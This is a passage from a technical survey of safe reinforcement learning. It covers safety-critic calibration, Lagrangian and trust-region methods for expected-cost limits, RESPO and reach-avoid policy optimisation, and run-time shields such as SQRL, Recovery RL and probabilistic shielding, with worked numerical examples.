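A critic is calibrated if its estimates match observed frequencies, so that a violation follows in one out of ten cases where it predicts 0.1. A critic can rank actions perfectly without being calibrated, but then a limit of 0.05 on its estimates does not correspond to a known probability of violation. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that safety critics in general learn substitute values that differ from the actual probability of staying safe, which can make policies needlessly cautious. Discounted critics have this problem even with perfect training, because their training target is itself a substitute value.

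The expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across groups of similar predictions. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each prediction and its outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Under deterministic transitions, a perfect critic has a Brier score of 0. At E, even the correct prediction of 0.1 averages a score of 0.09, because individual falls are unpredictable.

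Several recent methods train an ensemble of critics from different initial weights or on different samples of the data. *BCPPO* (2026), which uses such an ensemble for cumulative cost, warns that disagreement between critics can reflect limited data or unstable training, but does not measure the randomness of outcomes or prove that an action is unsafe. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a method for automated driving, separates randomness in outcomes from lack of knowledge. Each critic predicts a distribution of returns, whose spread measures the randomness, while the divergence between critics measures the lack of knowledge.

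For violations the separation is simpler, since the outcome is either 0 or 1. If critic $i$ predicts $p_i$ and the average prediction is $\bar p$, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big[(p_i-\bar p)^2\big]}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

After many trips from E, ten critics might all predict 0.1, and the whole variance of 0.09 is noise. For the bridge that either always holds or always collapses, nine critics might predict 0 and one might predict 1. The average and variance are the same, but all of the variance now comes from disagreement among the critics, which a single test crossing could remove.

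When critics disagree, designers usually choose a cautious estimate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest estimate of four cost critics, and describes this as a heuristic for deployment. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses an upper confidence bound, and Ju and colleagues use the conditional value at risk across their ensemble. All three methods depend on at least one critic detecting the danger. If 100 trips from a state have produced no violation, every sample of those trips is also free of violations, so all the critics may estimate a risk near 0 even though a risk of 3 per cent is still consistent with the data.

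An ensemble also takes longer to run. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a critic that outputs both a risk estimate and a measure of epistemic uncertainty in one pass. The robot switches to a recovery policy if either is too high. In a test on a fixed region of failures, the measured uncertainty fell steadily as the share of training runs used rose from 10 to 100 per cent. On a task where a robot arm plugs in a USB connector, the expected calibration error was 0.07, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble. When the scene differed from the training data, the errors were 0.09 and 0.30. Shithil and Liu present these figures as a test of the uncertainty estimates, so the figures do not directly establish that a predicted risk of 0.1 means one violation in ten.

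The way this critic learns could in fact make it underestimate small risks. It converts each target $y$ to $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$, after moving targets of 0 and 1 slightly inwards, and fits a distribution to the results. Averaging on this scale does not recover the average probability. At E, with targets of 0.01 and 0.99 instead of 0 and 1 and no discount, the average converts back to 0.025 instead of 0.1. With targets of 0.001 and 0.999 it is 0.004. (Shithil and Liu do not discuss this effect, which would disappear if each action had only one outcome.)

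In the USB experiments, each method trained on the physical robot in three sessions of three hours. SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 35 for a standard safety critic with the same recovery policy. Using SEVI's risk estimate without its measure of ignorance resulted in an average of 32. On the two simulated tasks, the risk estimate alone led to slightly more unsafe events than the standard critic, and the full method again had the fewest. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from intervening when the critic had too little data, not from better estimates of risk.

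## Optimising a policy under an expected-cost limit

A safety critic estimates the risk of a given policy. To find a better policy, the training algorithm also has to weigh risk against reward. Most methods for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) penalise expected cost and adjust the weight of the penalty until the policy meets the limit.

### A price for risk

The price is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit, the Lagrangian is

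$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The penalty $w$ in the first section was a multiplier that the designer chose in advance. A Lagrangian method learns it instead, by alternating between two updates. The policy update makes an action more likely if $Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a)$ is above the policy's average in that state, where $Q_r$ is a reward critic and $Q_c$ the safety critic. The multiplier update is

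$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\},$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ a step size. The price rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

In the two-route example, a policy that takes "short" with probability $p$ has a return of $6+4p$ and a violation probability of $0.1p$. With a limit of 0.05, the Lagrangian is

$$L = 6 + 0.05\lambda + p\,(4 - 0.1\lambda).$$

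The two routes tie at $\lambda = 40$. When $\lambda$ is smaller, the best choice is always "short", and when it is larger, always "long". The maximum of $L$ over $p$ is $10 - 0.05\lambda$ below 40 and $6 + 0.05\lambda$ above it, so it is lowest at $\lambda = 40$, where it equals 8. This is the return of the best policy within the limit, the equal mixture of routes from the first section.

So the multiplier gives the best achievable return, but not the policy that achieves it. When the multiplier is 40, $L = 8$ for every value of $p$, including $p=1$, which has twice the permitted risk, so only the constraint itself can identify the equal mixture as the solution.

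Randomised policies can be optimal even when transitions are deterministic. If E always led to F, "short" would have a cost of 1, and the routes would tie at a penalty of 4 per unit of cost. On average, the best policy would then take the fatal route once in twenty runs and earn 6.2 per run. Risk from the policy's own randomisation counts towards an expected-cost limit in the same way as risk from the environment.

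### Why training can oscillate

Suppose the algorithm fully optimises the policy after each change of $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 40, the agent always takes "short", its cost is 0.05 over the limit, and $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ is above 40, the agent always takes "long", its cost is 0.05 under the limit, and $\lambda$ falls. The policy keeps switching between the two and never has a risk of 0.05.

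Smaller policy updates do not stop the oscillation. The share $p$ then changes in proportion to $40-\lambda$, and $\lambda$ changes in proportion to $p - 0.5$, so the pair circles around $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 40$ without getting closer, like a frictionless pendulum. The oscillation that Lee and colleagues found in their corridor had a different cause. They required a deterministic policy, and each switch made the previous risk estimates obsolete. Here the oscillation occurs even if the policy can randomise and the critic is exact. An entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of action random, damps the oscillation and lets the pair settle, though in larger problems it usually reduces the reward somewhat.

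Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an alternating algorithm that updates the multiplier $\lambda$ after every episode. With a limit of 0.05 on the violation probability, $\lambda$ rises by $0.95\eta$ after an episode with a violation and falls by $0.05\eta$ after one without. On average, $\lambda$ therefore stays constant when one episode in twenty contains a violation.

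They prove that the average return over all the policies in the sequence is eventually at least

$$P^* - \frac{\eta(1-\delta)^2}{2} - \varepsilon,$$

where $P^*$ is the best return within the limit $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ is how far each policy falls short of the maximum for its multiplier. In the two-route example, the alternating policies earn 10 and 6, which average 8. The theorem says nothing about the last policy, which may well be "short". To use the average, a designer can save the policies from training and draw one at random before each episode, which amounts to tossing the coin again.

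A smaller $\eta$ tightens the guarantee but slows learning. A companion theorem bounds the error of the best multiplier found so far, measured in units of return. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 1$, the bound for the two-route example falls below 1 after about 1,500 multiplier updates, even with exact policy optimisation. Chen and colleagues' experiments use a version that needs less computation, with a single policy update per multiplier update. The theorems do not cover this version.

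### Trust regions and Lyapunov functions

Trust-region methods solve a small constrained problem at every policy update. Ganai and colleagues, who developed RESPO, trace most of these methods to Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO, 2017). CPO uses its critics to approximate how reward and cost would change under policies close to the current one. It then moves to the best of these that appears to satisfy the limit, and shortens the step if a check shows the approximation was too optimistic.

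The cost in the two-route example is exactly proportional to $p$, so a trust-region method that starts from "long" and has exact critics raises $p$ to 0.5 and stops there. In larger problems the method's approximation is good only near the old policy, so the new policy may slightly exceed the limit. Ganai and colleagues describe trust-region methods as requiring a lot of computation. CRPO, a simpler related method, takes a step towards higher reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and a step towards lower cost otherwise. In the example, $p$ would fluctuate around 0.5 by an amount that depends on the step size.

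A Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory, turns the overall limit into a separate condition for each state. It assigns every state a cost budget $\ell(s) \ge 0$, with a budget of at most $d$ at the start. The agent may use only policies that satisfy

$$c(s) + \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\ell(s') \;\le\; \ell(s)$$

in every state, where the sum is zero once the episode has ended. Applying the condition repeatedly along a run shows that the expected remaining cost from any state is at most its budget, so the expected cost from the start is at most $d$.

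For the two routes, suitable budgets are 1 at F, 0 at G, 0.1 at E and 0.05 at S. The condition at S is then $0.1p \le 0.05$, which gives $p \le 0.5$. One way to set the budgets is to take a policy that already satisfies the limit, compute its expected cost from each state, and add the unused part of the limit. "Long" has no cost from S, so the whole limit of 0.05 is unused. A poor division of the budget can exclude the best policy, but every policy that meets the condition still satisfies the limit.

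The remaining budget can never rise during a run if both the transitions and the policy are deterministic. If either is random, only the average next budget has to stay within the current budget, so the budget at E can be twice the budget at S.

### What an average leaves open

The limit also applies only to the average over start states. A delivery robot might start half its runs at a dock beside a ledge, where its risk is 0.1, and half at a dock with no risk. Its average risk of 0.05 would meet a limit of 0.05, but people at the ledge would face a risk of 0.1 whenever a run started there. To limit the risk from every start state, the algorithm needs a multiplier that varies by state, as in Yu and colleagues' RCRL.

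If the cost counts unsafe steps, the average also depends on both how often violations happen and how long they last. Suppose a third route also earns 10, but the agent has a 0.01 probability of sliding into a ditch and spending 20 unsafe steps there. Its average cost is 0.2. "Short" has a 0.1 probability of a single unsafe step, so its average cost is 0.1. The ditch route therefore has twice the average cost of "short", although a violation is one-tenth as likely.

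A chance limit of 0.05 allows the ditch route in every run. If the alternative is "long", a limit of 0.05 on the average number of unsafe steps allows the ditch route in only a quarter of runs. Raising that limit to 0.2 would allow the route in every run, but would also allow an action with a 0.2 chance of a single unsafe step, which the chance limit forbids. No single limit on the average therefore matches the chance limit in both cases.

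By Boole's inequality, a limit of $\delta$ on the average number of unsafe steps does guarantee a violation probability of at most $\delta$. Chen and colleagues bound the reward lost by using it as a substitute. For episodes of $T+1$ steps,

$$\hat P \;\le\; P^* \;\le\; \hat P + \hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the highest return under the average-cost limit, $\hat\lambda$ is the multiplier for that problem, and cost is the fraction of the episode that is unsafe.

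This bound can be very loose. Suppose the agent chooses between "long" and the ditch route in episodes of 100 steps. The average-cost limit allows a return of 7 and the chance limit a return of 10, so the loss is 3. The multiplier is 2,000, because one unsafe step is only a hundredth of the episode, and the theorem permits a loss of up to 99. Chen and colleagues point out that the two limits are equivalent at $\delta = 0$, but that the multiplier depends on $\delta$. The theorem establishes which limit gives the better return, but gives little information about the size of the difference.

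Chen and colleagues also derive a policy gradient for the chance constraint itself. Its simplest form makes every action in a safe episode more likely and changes nothing after an episode with a violation, which wastes much of the data when violations are common. An improved version weights each action by the estimated probability of staying safe afterwards, and ignores actions taken after a violation. That probability is 1 minus the value of an undiscounted safety critic. Chen and colleagues prove that the new weights vary less, but acknowledge that the proof leaves out another factor in the gradient. An ordinary policy gradient gives the same result, up to a term that averages to zero, if only the first violation in an episode has a cost.

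Estimates of this gradient become noisy in long episodes, because each depends on whether the entire episode was safe. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise in which the agent receives a bonus of $\lambda$ at each step if the last $N+1$ steps were all safe. With $N=0$ this is the average-cost method, and with $N=T$ it rewards only completely safe episodes. They prove that the violation probability is at most $\delta$ if the expected number of these $(N+1)$-step windows containing an unsafe step is at most $\delta$.

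Intermediate windows can make this condition stricter than either extreme. In an episode of 100 steps, an isolated unsafe step in the middle affects one window of length 1, eleven windows of length 11 and one window of length 100. Chen and Paternain's algorithm avoids this problem because it adjusts $\lambda$ according to the share of completely safe episodes, whatever the window length. In tests with a simulated ball and car on three tasks each, they report that intermediate windows gave a better trade-off between return and safety than either extreme.

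### Weighting reward by estimated infeasibility

Ganai and colleagues object that a CMDP limit takes much tuning and usually permits some violations even where the agent could avoid them all. Their method, RESPO, has no adjustable limit. It demands zero cost where zero cost is possible, and gives reward less weight where it is not. The weight depends on $\hat\phi(s)$, a learned estimate of the violation probability under the safest policy. The training objective is

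$$\min_\pi \max_\lambda \; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(1-\hat\phi(s)\big)\big(-V(s) + \lambda V_c(s)\big) + \hat\phi(s)\,V_c(s)\Big],$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted reward and $V_c$ the expected discounted cost under the current policy. If $\hat\phi(s) = 0$, this is an ordinary Lagrangian with a limit of zero. If $\hat\phi(s) = 1$, the reward disappears and the agent only reduces cost.

In between, dividing by the weight on reward gives an effective price of

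$$\lambda + \frac{\hat\phi(s)}{1-\hat\phi(s)}.$$

The second term is 0.11 at an estimated risk of 0.1, 1 at 0.5, and 99 at 0.99. Once $\lambda$ is large, moderate risk hardly changes the trade-off within a state. It matters more for the multiplier itself, which rises in proportion to $(1-\hat\phi(s))\,Q_c(s,a)$. A state where a violation is certain therefore does not raise the price elsewhere. Under an ordinary Lagrangian with a limit of zero, unavoidable cost keeps pushing the price up until reward no longer matters. (The paper's algorithm prints the multiplier step with a minus sign, but the proof uses the plus sign that this reasoning requires.)

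Since costs are never negative, RESPO's multiplier never falls. In the two-route example, it rises past 40, the agent switches to "long", and the multiplier then stays constant. There is no oscillation, but the agent earns 6 instead of 8 because RESPO has no setting that allows a risk of 0.05.

Small unavoidable risks are harder to handle. If "long" had a violation probability of 0.001, RESPO would give its cost 99.9 per cent of the full weight in the multiplier update. The multiplier would keep rising until it reached its cap or its learning rate decayed to zero, and the agent would give up more and more reward for tiny reductions in risk. This case cannot occur when both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

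Ganai and colleagues want the agent to return to safety from states where a violation is unavoidable. RCRL does not ensure this. They prove that, in deterministic systems, RESPO's optimal policy returns whenever some policy can, if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Suppose returning incurs a cost of 1 per step for ten steps, while staying outside the safe region incurs a cost of 1 every twenty steps forever. With a discount factor of 0.999, the total discounted cost is 10.0 for returning and 49.5 for staying outside, so the agent returns. With 0.99, the value in their experiments, the totals are 9.6 and 4.5, so the agent stays outside. In a demonstration with a simple two-dimensional system, RESPO returned to the safe region and RCRL did not.

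The reward and cost critics must learn fastest, followed by the policy, then $\hat\phi$, then the multiplier $\lambda$. This order matters because $\hat\phi$ should describe the safest policy but is trained on the current one. The current policy is close to the safest when $\lambda$ is large and the policy has had time to adapt. If $\hat\phi$ learns too fast, it measures the risk of a policy that still takes avoidable risks, and marks states as infeasible where a better policy could avoid any violation.

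The main theorem is that the policy converges with probability one to a local optimum of RESPO's objective. It assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and costs, and smooth function approximators flexible enough for the critics to reach their exact values. There must also be a policy with zero cost from every start state where the safest policy has zero risk. Each learning rate must shrink slowly enough for learning to continue and eventually become negligible compared with the next faster one.

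The experiments follow this order but not the exact condition. The initial rates were 0.001, 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00005, and all four declined linearly to zero, so their ratios stayed constant. The theorem also does not bound the error after a finite amount of training or limit violations during training.

The maximum value of $\lambda$ must be large enough for any reduction in cost to outweigh any gain in reward. Ganai and colleagues derive a sufficient value that is inversely proportional to the smallest probability with which the agent reaches a state. For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, episodes of 100 steps and costs that differ by at least 1, this value is about 270 if everything is deterministic and about 27,000 if the smallest probability is 0.01. Rarer dangers therefore require a larger maximum $\lambda$, just as they require larger fixed penalties in the section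 on deterministic rules.

Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds and nine million steps of interaction per run. Two tasks came from Safety Gym (a car that must reach a goal and a point robot that must press buttons, both among hazards), two from a PyBullet suite (a ball on a run with a speed limit and a drone flying in a circle), and two from MuJoCo (a running "cheetah" and a reaching arm). The policies were stochastic in all six tasks, but they report adding noise to the transitions only in the drone task (5 per cent Gaussian noise at each step), so the results provide little evidence about stochastic transitions.

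RESPO generally had the highest reward among the safe methods, with few violations. It had none with the cheetah and almost none with the ball and the drone. In the button task, RCRL earned slightly more but had over three times as many violations. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with a learned multiplier, earned the most in the drone task but had many more violations than RESPO. In most tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost settled near its limit, which was above zero. RESPO's target is zero, so part of the difference in violations reflects the different targets.

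In a more informative test, with a limit of zero for both methods, PPO-Lagrangian had few violations but almost no reward, because its multiplier quickly became too large. Combining RCRL's constraint on the largest violation with RESPO's estimate $\hat\phi$ gave decent rewards but very high costs. Both the weighting and the cumulative cost therefore contribute to RESPO's results.

Changing the learning rate of $\hat\phi$ by a factor of ten in either direction roughly halved the reward and left violations mostly unchanged. Changing it by a factor of a hundred reduced the reward to almost zero. So the order of the learning rates matters in practice, and a designer may have to tune these rates instead of a cost limit.

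RESPO can also rank several constraints, using a separate $\hat\phi$ for each hard one. Two simulated drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel without hitting the walls, while staying at least 0.5 metres apart and preferably no more than 0.8 metres apart. Ganai and colleagues gave priority to avoiding the walls. With RESPO, the drones never touched the walls and only briefly came too close to each other, but they hit a wall with every other method in the comparison.

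### Reaching a goal with a required probability

An agent that starts in a safe state can satisfy every limit described so far by standing still. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require at least a given probability that the agent reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state. Subject to that, the agent should minimise a cumulative cost, which here measures something other than safety, such as energy use. For example, a warehouse vehicle should reach its loading dock without hitting anyone and use as little battery as possible.

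Their method, Reach-Avoid Probability-Constrained Policy Optimization (RAPCPO), learns a value $V$ from two functions. The function $g$ is $-M$ at the target and positive elsewhere, and $h$ is $M$ at an unsafe state and $-M$ elsewhere, for some constant $M>0$. The backup is

$$V(x) = \max\Big\{h(x),\; \min\big\{g(x),\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}\Big\}.$$

The value is $-M$ at the target and $M$ at an unsafe state. Elsewhere it is the discounted average over next states, capped at $g(x)$. Because of the discount, the backup is a contraction with a single solution. Wherever this solution is negative, Pan and colleagues prove that

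$$\mathbb{P}(\text{success from } x) \;\ge\; -\frac{V(x)}{M}.$$

For the two-route example with $M=1$, the value at E is $\gamma(0.1 - 0.9) = -0.8\gamma$. The theorem therefore guarantees a success probability of at least $0.8\gamma$, while the true probability is 0.9. The bound is low even without a discount because each fall cancels a success. Guaranteeing a success probability of 0.95 at E would require a violation probability of at most 0.025.

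A simpler backup, with 1 at the target, 0 at unsafe states and a discounted average elsewhere, would give the tighter bound $0.9\gamma$. Pan and colleagues prefer theirs because $g$ can vary with the distance to the target, which lets the agent learn from it before its first success. With equal training, the agent reached the target in 94 per cent of runs using their backup and 32 per cent using the simpler one on one task, and in 80 per cent and 44 per cent respectively on another.

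The training updates use one sampled next state, so they average after taking the minimum instead of before. As with the margins in the section on the Bellman equation, this changes the result. If $g(E) = 0.2$ and there is no discount, the bound at E is 0.88 instead of 0.8. This is still a valid lower bound because capping can reduce the weight of a violation but never adds to the weight of a success, since $g$ is positive outside the target.

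Discounting is a bigger problem in long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the setting in the experiments, an agent that is certain to succeed after 1,000 steps has a lower bound of only 0.37 on its success probability. RAPCPO therefore divides the bound by a learned compensation factor, the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs, where $T$ is the number of steps to the target. If $V$ and the factor were exact, the result would still be a lower bound, since $-V/M$ is at most the factor times the success probability. In practice, networks estimate both, and dividing by a small factor magnifies their errors. Pan and colleagues do not treat the result as a certified bound.

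RAPCPO does not use a multiplier. Where the compensated estimate is below the required probability, it updates the policy only to raise the chance of success. Elsewhere, it also updates the policy to reduce cost. If the gradients for success and cost conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other. The success rate therefore tends to end up above the required level. With a single parameter, such as the share of "short", conflicting gradients are exactly opposite and cancel, so the policy can stop changing before it reaches the lowest permitted cost.

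The appendix gives only a sketch of the proof that the policy converges to a local optimum of this substitute objective. According to the main text, the policy converges to a stationary point, which need not be an optimum. Neither result guarantees that the final policy meets the required probability.

Pan and colleagues tested RAPCPO on two tasks, a hopping robot and the cheetah, with 10 per cent Gaussian noise on the actions. They compared it with RESPO, PPO with a fixed penalty, two methods that strictly enforce a cost budget (Sauté and CPPO), and RC-PPO, which assumes deterministic transitions. The table gives the average cost over all runs.

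| Method | Hopper | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| RAPCPO | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| Sauté | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| CPPO | 68.8 | 57.2 |
| RC-PPO | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| RESPO | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 106.5 | 121.9 |

RAPCPO also reached the target more often than the other methods. Sauté and CPPO kept their costs down partly by staying in safe places without completing the task. The comparison with RESPO is less direct, because RESPO is not designed to minimise energy use or guarantee arrival. Pan and colleagues had to give it a reward for approaching the target and a cost budget equal to RAPCPO's average cost.

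In deterministic tasks with equal training, RAPCPO outperformed even RC-PPO, which is designed for such tasks. RAPCPO reached the target in 78 per cent of runs in a navigation task and 89 per cent with a simulated aeroplane, compared with 62 and 74 per cent for RC-PPO. Averaging over possible next states therefore did not put RAPCPO at a disadvantage when only one next state was possible at each step.

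In all these experiments the required success probability was only 0.5, far below what a safety-critical system would need. When Pan and colleagues varied it for the hopping robot, values from 0.1 to 0.7 produced high success rates at moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, cost rose sharply and success barely improved. At these settings the required probability worked more as a tuning parameter than as a limit that the policy only just met.

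## Blocking risky actions while the agent runs

Even a policy trained under a cost limit can output a dangerous action, especially early in training. A run-time filter, often called a shield, therefore checks each action before the agent takes it. The safety critic estimates the action's risk, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold, the filter substitutes another action.

### Drawing another action

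The simplest substitute is a different action from the same policy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use this approach in SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). Their filter removes every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

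With continuous actions, the algorithm samples several candidate actions, discards the risky ones and picks from the rest. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the remainder of the episode.

SQRL trains in two phases. The agent first practises an easier task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator. In this phase, the algorithm picks actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because their outcomes are the most informative about where the boundary lies. In the second phase, the agent learns the real task with the filter on. A Lagrangian term in the training objective also discourages the policy from proposing actions that the filter would reject.

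Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, a "drunk spider" with noisy movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. It fell into a pit in about 1 per cent of episodes. In the second, a four-legged robot had practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning, and about three times as often without the safety critic. In the third, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. With SQRL it dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the unfiltered algorithm performed the rotation better.

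The threshold also changed the spider's route, which went round the pits at 0.05 and between them at 0.2. A designer can therefore use the threshold to make the agent more or less cautious, but this test does not establish that the failure rate matches the chosen threshold.

The filter's threshold probably doesn't limit the actual probability of failure, because the critic discounts delayed failures. With the default threshold of 0.1 and risk discount of 0.7, the filter allows an action that is certain to cause a fall seven steps later, since its discounted risk is $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, which is below the threshold.

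Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered policy's discounted failure probability stays below the threshold. The proof assumes an exact critic and practice data that cover everything the agent meets later. It also assumes that every transition into a failure state has a probability of either zero or more than $\epsilon$. This last assumption excludes a robot with a one-in-a-hundred chance of slipping at each step, although such small risks are the hardest for this kind of filter to control.

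### Switching to a recovery policy

Resampling actions helps only if the policy sometimes proposes a safe one. If a car's policy nearly always accelerates into a bend, a hundred samples may not include braking. Recovery RL therefore trains a second policy, the recovery policy, to minimise the safety critic's value. When the critic's value for the task policy's action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

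Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a network that outputs the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based version uses a learned model of the environment to search 5 to 15 steps ahead for a sequence of actions with low total risk.

Switching complicates the task policy's training. Suppose the task policy proposes "short" in the two-route example and the recovery policy takes "long" instead, earning 6. If the algorithm stores this experience under "long", the task policy learns nothing about what happens when it proposes "short" and may keep proposing it indefinitely. Recovery RL therefore relabels the experience, storing the reward of 6 under "short", the action that the task policy proposed. This treats the filter as part of the task policy's environment, in which proposing "short" leads to the long route. The safety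 critic still trains on the action that the agent took.

Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed a task in which a robot had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. But relabelled records go out of date when the critic changes, because the filter may then allow an action that it used to replace. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the environment non-stationary for the task policy and makes the policy's learning hard to analyse.

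The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five earlier ones, including SQRL, on six simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. Each method's score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations over the whole of training, with 1 added to each count. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. On the two block-lifting tasks, only its model-based version had a clear advantage.

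They also tested the model-free version on a surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles, using only camera images. Over three runs, its ratio of successes to violations, with one added to each count, was about three times that of the next best method. This ratio is useful for comparing methods but does not show whether any of them met a risk limit. For example, an agent with 99 successes and 4 violations scores 20, as does one with 399 successes and 19 violations.

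Most of the benefit depended on training the critic and the recovery policy before the agent began its task. In the block-lifting task, performance dropped sharply without this pretraining, but dropped much less when the two networks were pretrained and then not updated during the task. A thousand recorded transitions were enough for good performance, although the main experiments used 20,000.

A filter can fail because the critic misses the danger or because the recovery policy cannot avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In the main block-lifting task, it was in control for more than 95 per cent of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation, perhaps because it took over too late. On the surgical robot, it was never in control when a violation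 occurred, so the critic had missed the danger each time. The researchers suggest that when the critic does detect danger, the system could call a human supervisor instead of using the recovery policy.

### How small risks add up

Both filters check one action at a time. Suppose an agent can choose, at each of 100 steps, between a safe action and a more rewarding one with a 0.01 probability of a violation. A critic that assumes the safest behaviour after the current action gives the risky action a value of 0.01 every time, so it always passes a threshold of 0.01. If the agent takes it at every step, the probability of at least one violation is

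$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The critic's estimates are all correct, but it is a mistake to treat a limit on each action's risk as a limit on the risk of the whole run. With deterministic transitions and an exact critic, every action that passes the check has zero risk, so the whole run does too.

A critic that evaluates the filtered policy itself, as the critics in SQRL and Recovery RL are meant to, includes the risks that the agent will take later. If the agent knows how many steps remain, the filter allows the risky action at the last step, where the total risk is 0.01. One step earlier, the same action would bring the total to 0.0199, so the filter blocks it there and at every earlier step. The agent therefore takes the risky action only once, which keeps it within the limit.

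If the agent can't tell how many steps remain, a filter that either always allows the action or always blocks it has no consistent solution. The filter alternates between allowing and blocking, as in the corridor example of Lee and colleagues, because each change makes the critic's previous estimate out of date.

Discounting hides the accumulation even if the critic evaluates the right policy. If a robot has a violation probability $p$ at every step, the discounted critic settles at

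$$Q = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}.$$

With SQRL's default discount of 0.7 and $p=0.01$, the discounted risk is 0.023, well below the threshold of 0.1. But over one of the four-legged robot's 500-step episodes, the probability of at least one fall would be 99 per cent. SQRL's discount and threshold allow a constant risk of up to 4.8 per cent per step, and Recovery RL's settings for the maze allow up to 17.6 per cent.

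One remedy is to divide the total limit among the steps in advance. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) choose thresholds $\epsilon_0, \epsilon_1, \ldots$ that add up to at most $\epsilon$, for example $\epsilon/T$ at each of $T$ steps. They define the critic on the assumption that a backup policy takes over after the current action. By Boole's inequality, the task policy's actions then add at most $\epsilon$ to the violation probability. If the backup policy can cause a violation before the task policy first acts, that risk is additional.

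Equal shares can be wasteful, though. With a limit of 0.2 and 100 steps, each step gets 0.002. The agent can't take the short route, which has a risk of 0.1, even if it takes no other risk.

### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

The agent can avoid this waste by tracking how much risk it has left. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a number $q$, the safety level, to the state. The safety level starts at the overall limit and is the largest violation probability still allowed from the current state onwards.

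When the agent acts, it also chooses a new level $\alpha(s')$ for each possible next state. The new levels must satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q, \qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is the violation probability from $s'$ under the safest policy, which is 1 at a violation. The first condition ensures that the level never rises on average. Since the level equals 1 at every violation, the probability of ever reaching a violation cannot exceed the starting level. The second condition ensures that some policy can achieve each level the agent sets.

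Suppose the agent with the repeated 0.01 risk starts with a level of 0.05. After one risky action that ends well, its level is $(0.05-0.01)/0.99 = 0.0404$. After five such actions, it is 0.001, so the agent can take the action a sixth time only with a probability of about 0.1. Its total risk is then 0.05, however many steps remain.

In the two-route example with a limit of 0.05, the edge state E needs a level of at least 0.1. The agent can therefore take "short" with a probability of up to one half, which allows the best policy from the first section. A filter that blocked every action with a risk above 0.05 would always force the agent to take "long".

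The agent can also assign more risk to the outcomes where it is worth taking. Suppose that before choosing a route, the agent is equally likely to land in S or in a safe place where taking risks gains it nothing. It can assign 0.1 to S and 0 to the safe place, for an average of 0.05, and then take "short" whenever it reaches S. With deterministic transitions, there is only one next state, so the agent cannot divide risk between outcomes. The Lyapunov condition in the previous section has a similar form but fixes one budget for each state, whereas here the agent can give the same state different risk levels in different runs.

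The shield needs $\beta$ before training starts. Ordinary value iteration from zero approaches $\beta$ from below, so stopping it early underestimates the unavoidable risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which gives an upper bound on $\beta$. They prove that every policy in the shielded environment that depends only on the state and the level satisfies the limit. This guarantee applies from the first training episode because it does not depend on what the agent has learned. They also prove that with an exact $\beta$, the best of these policies is also the best of all safe policies.

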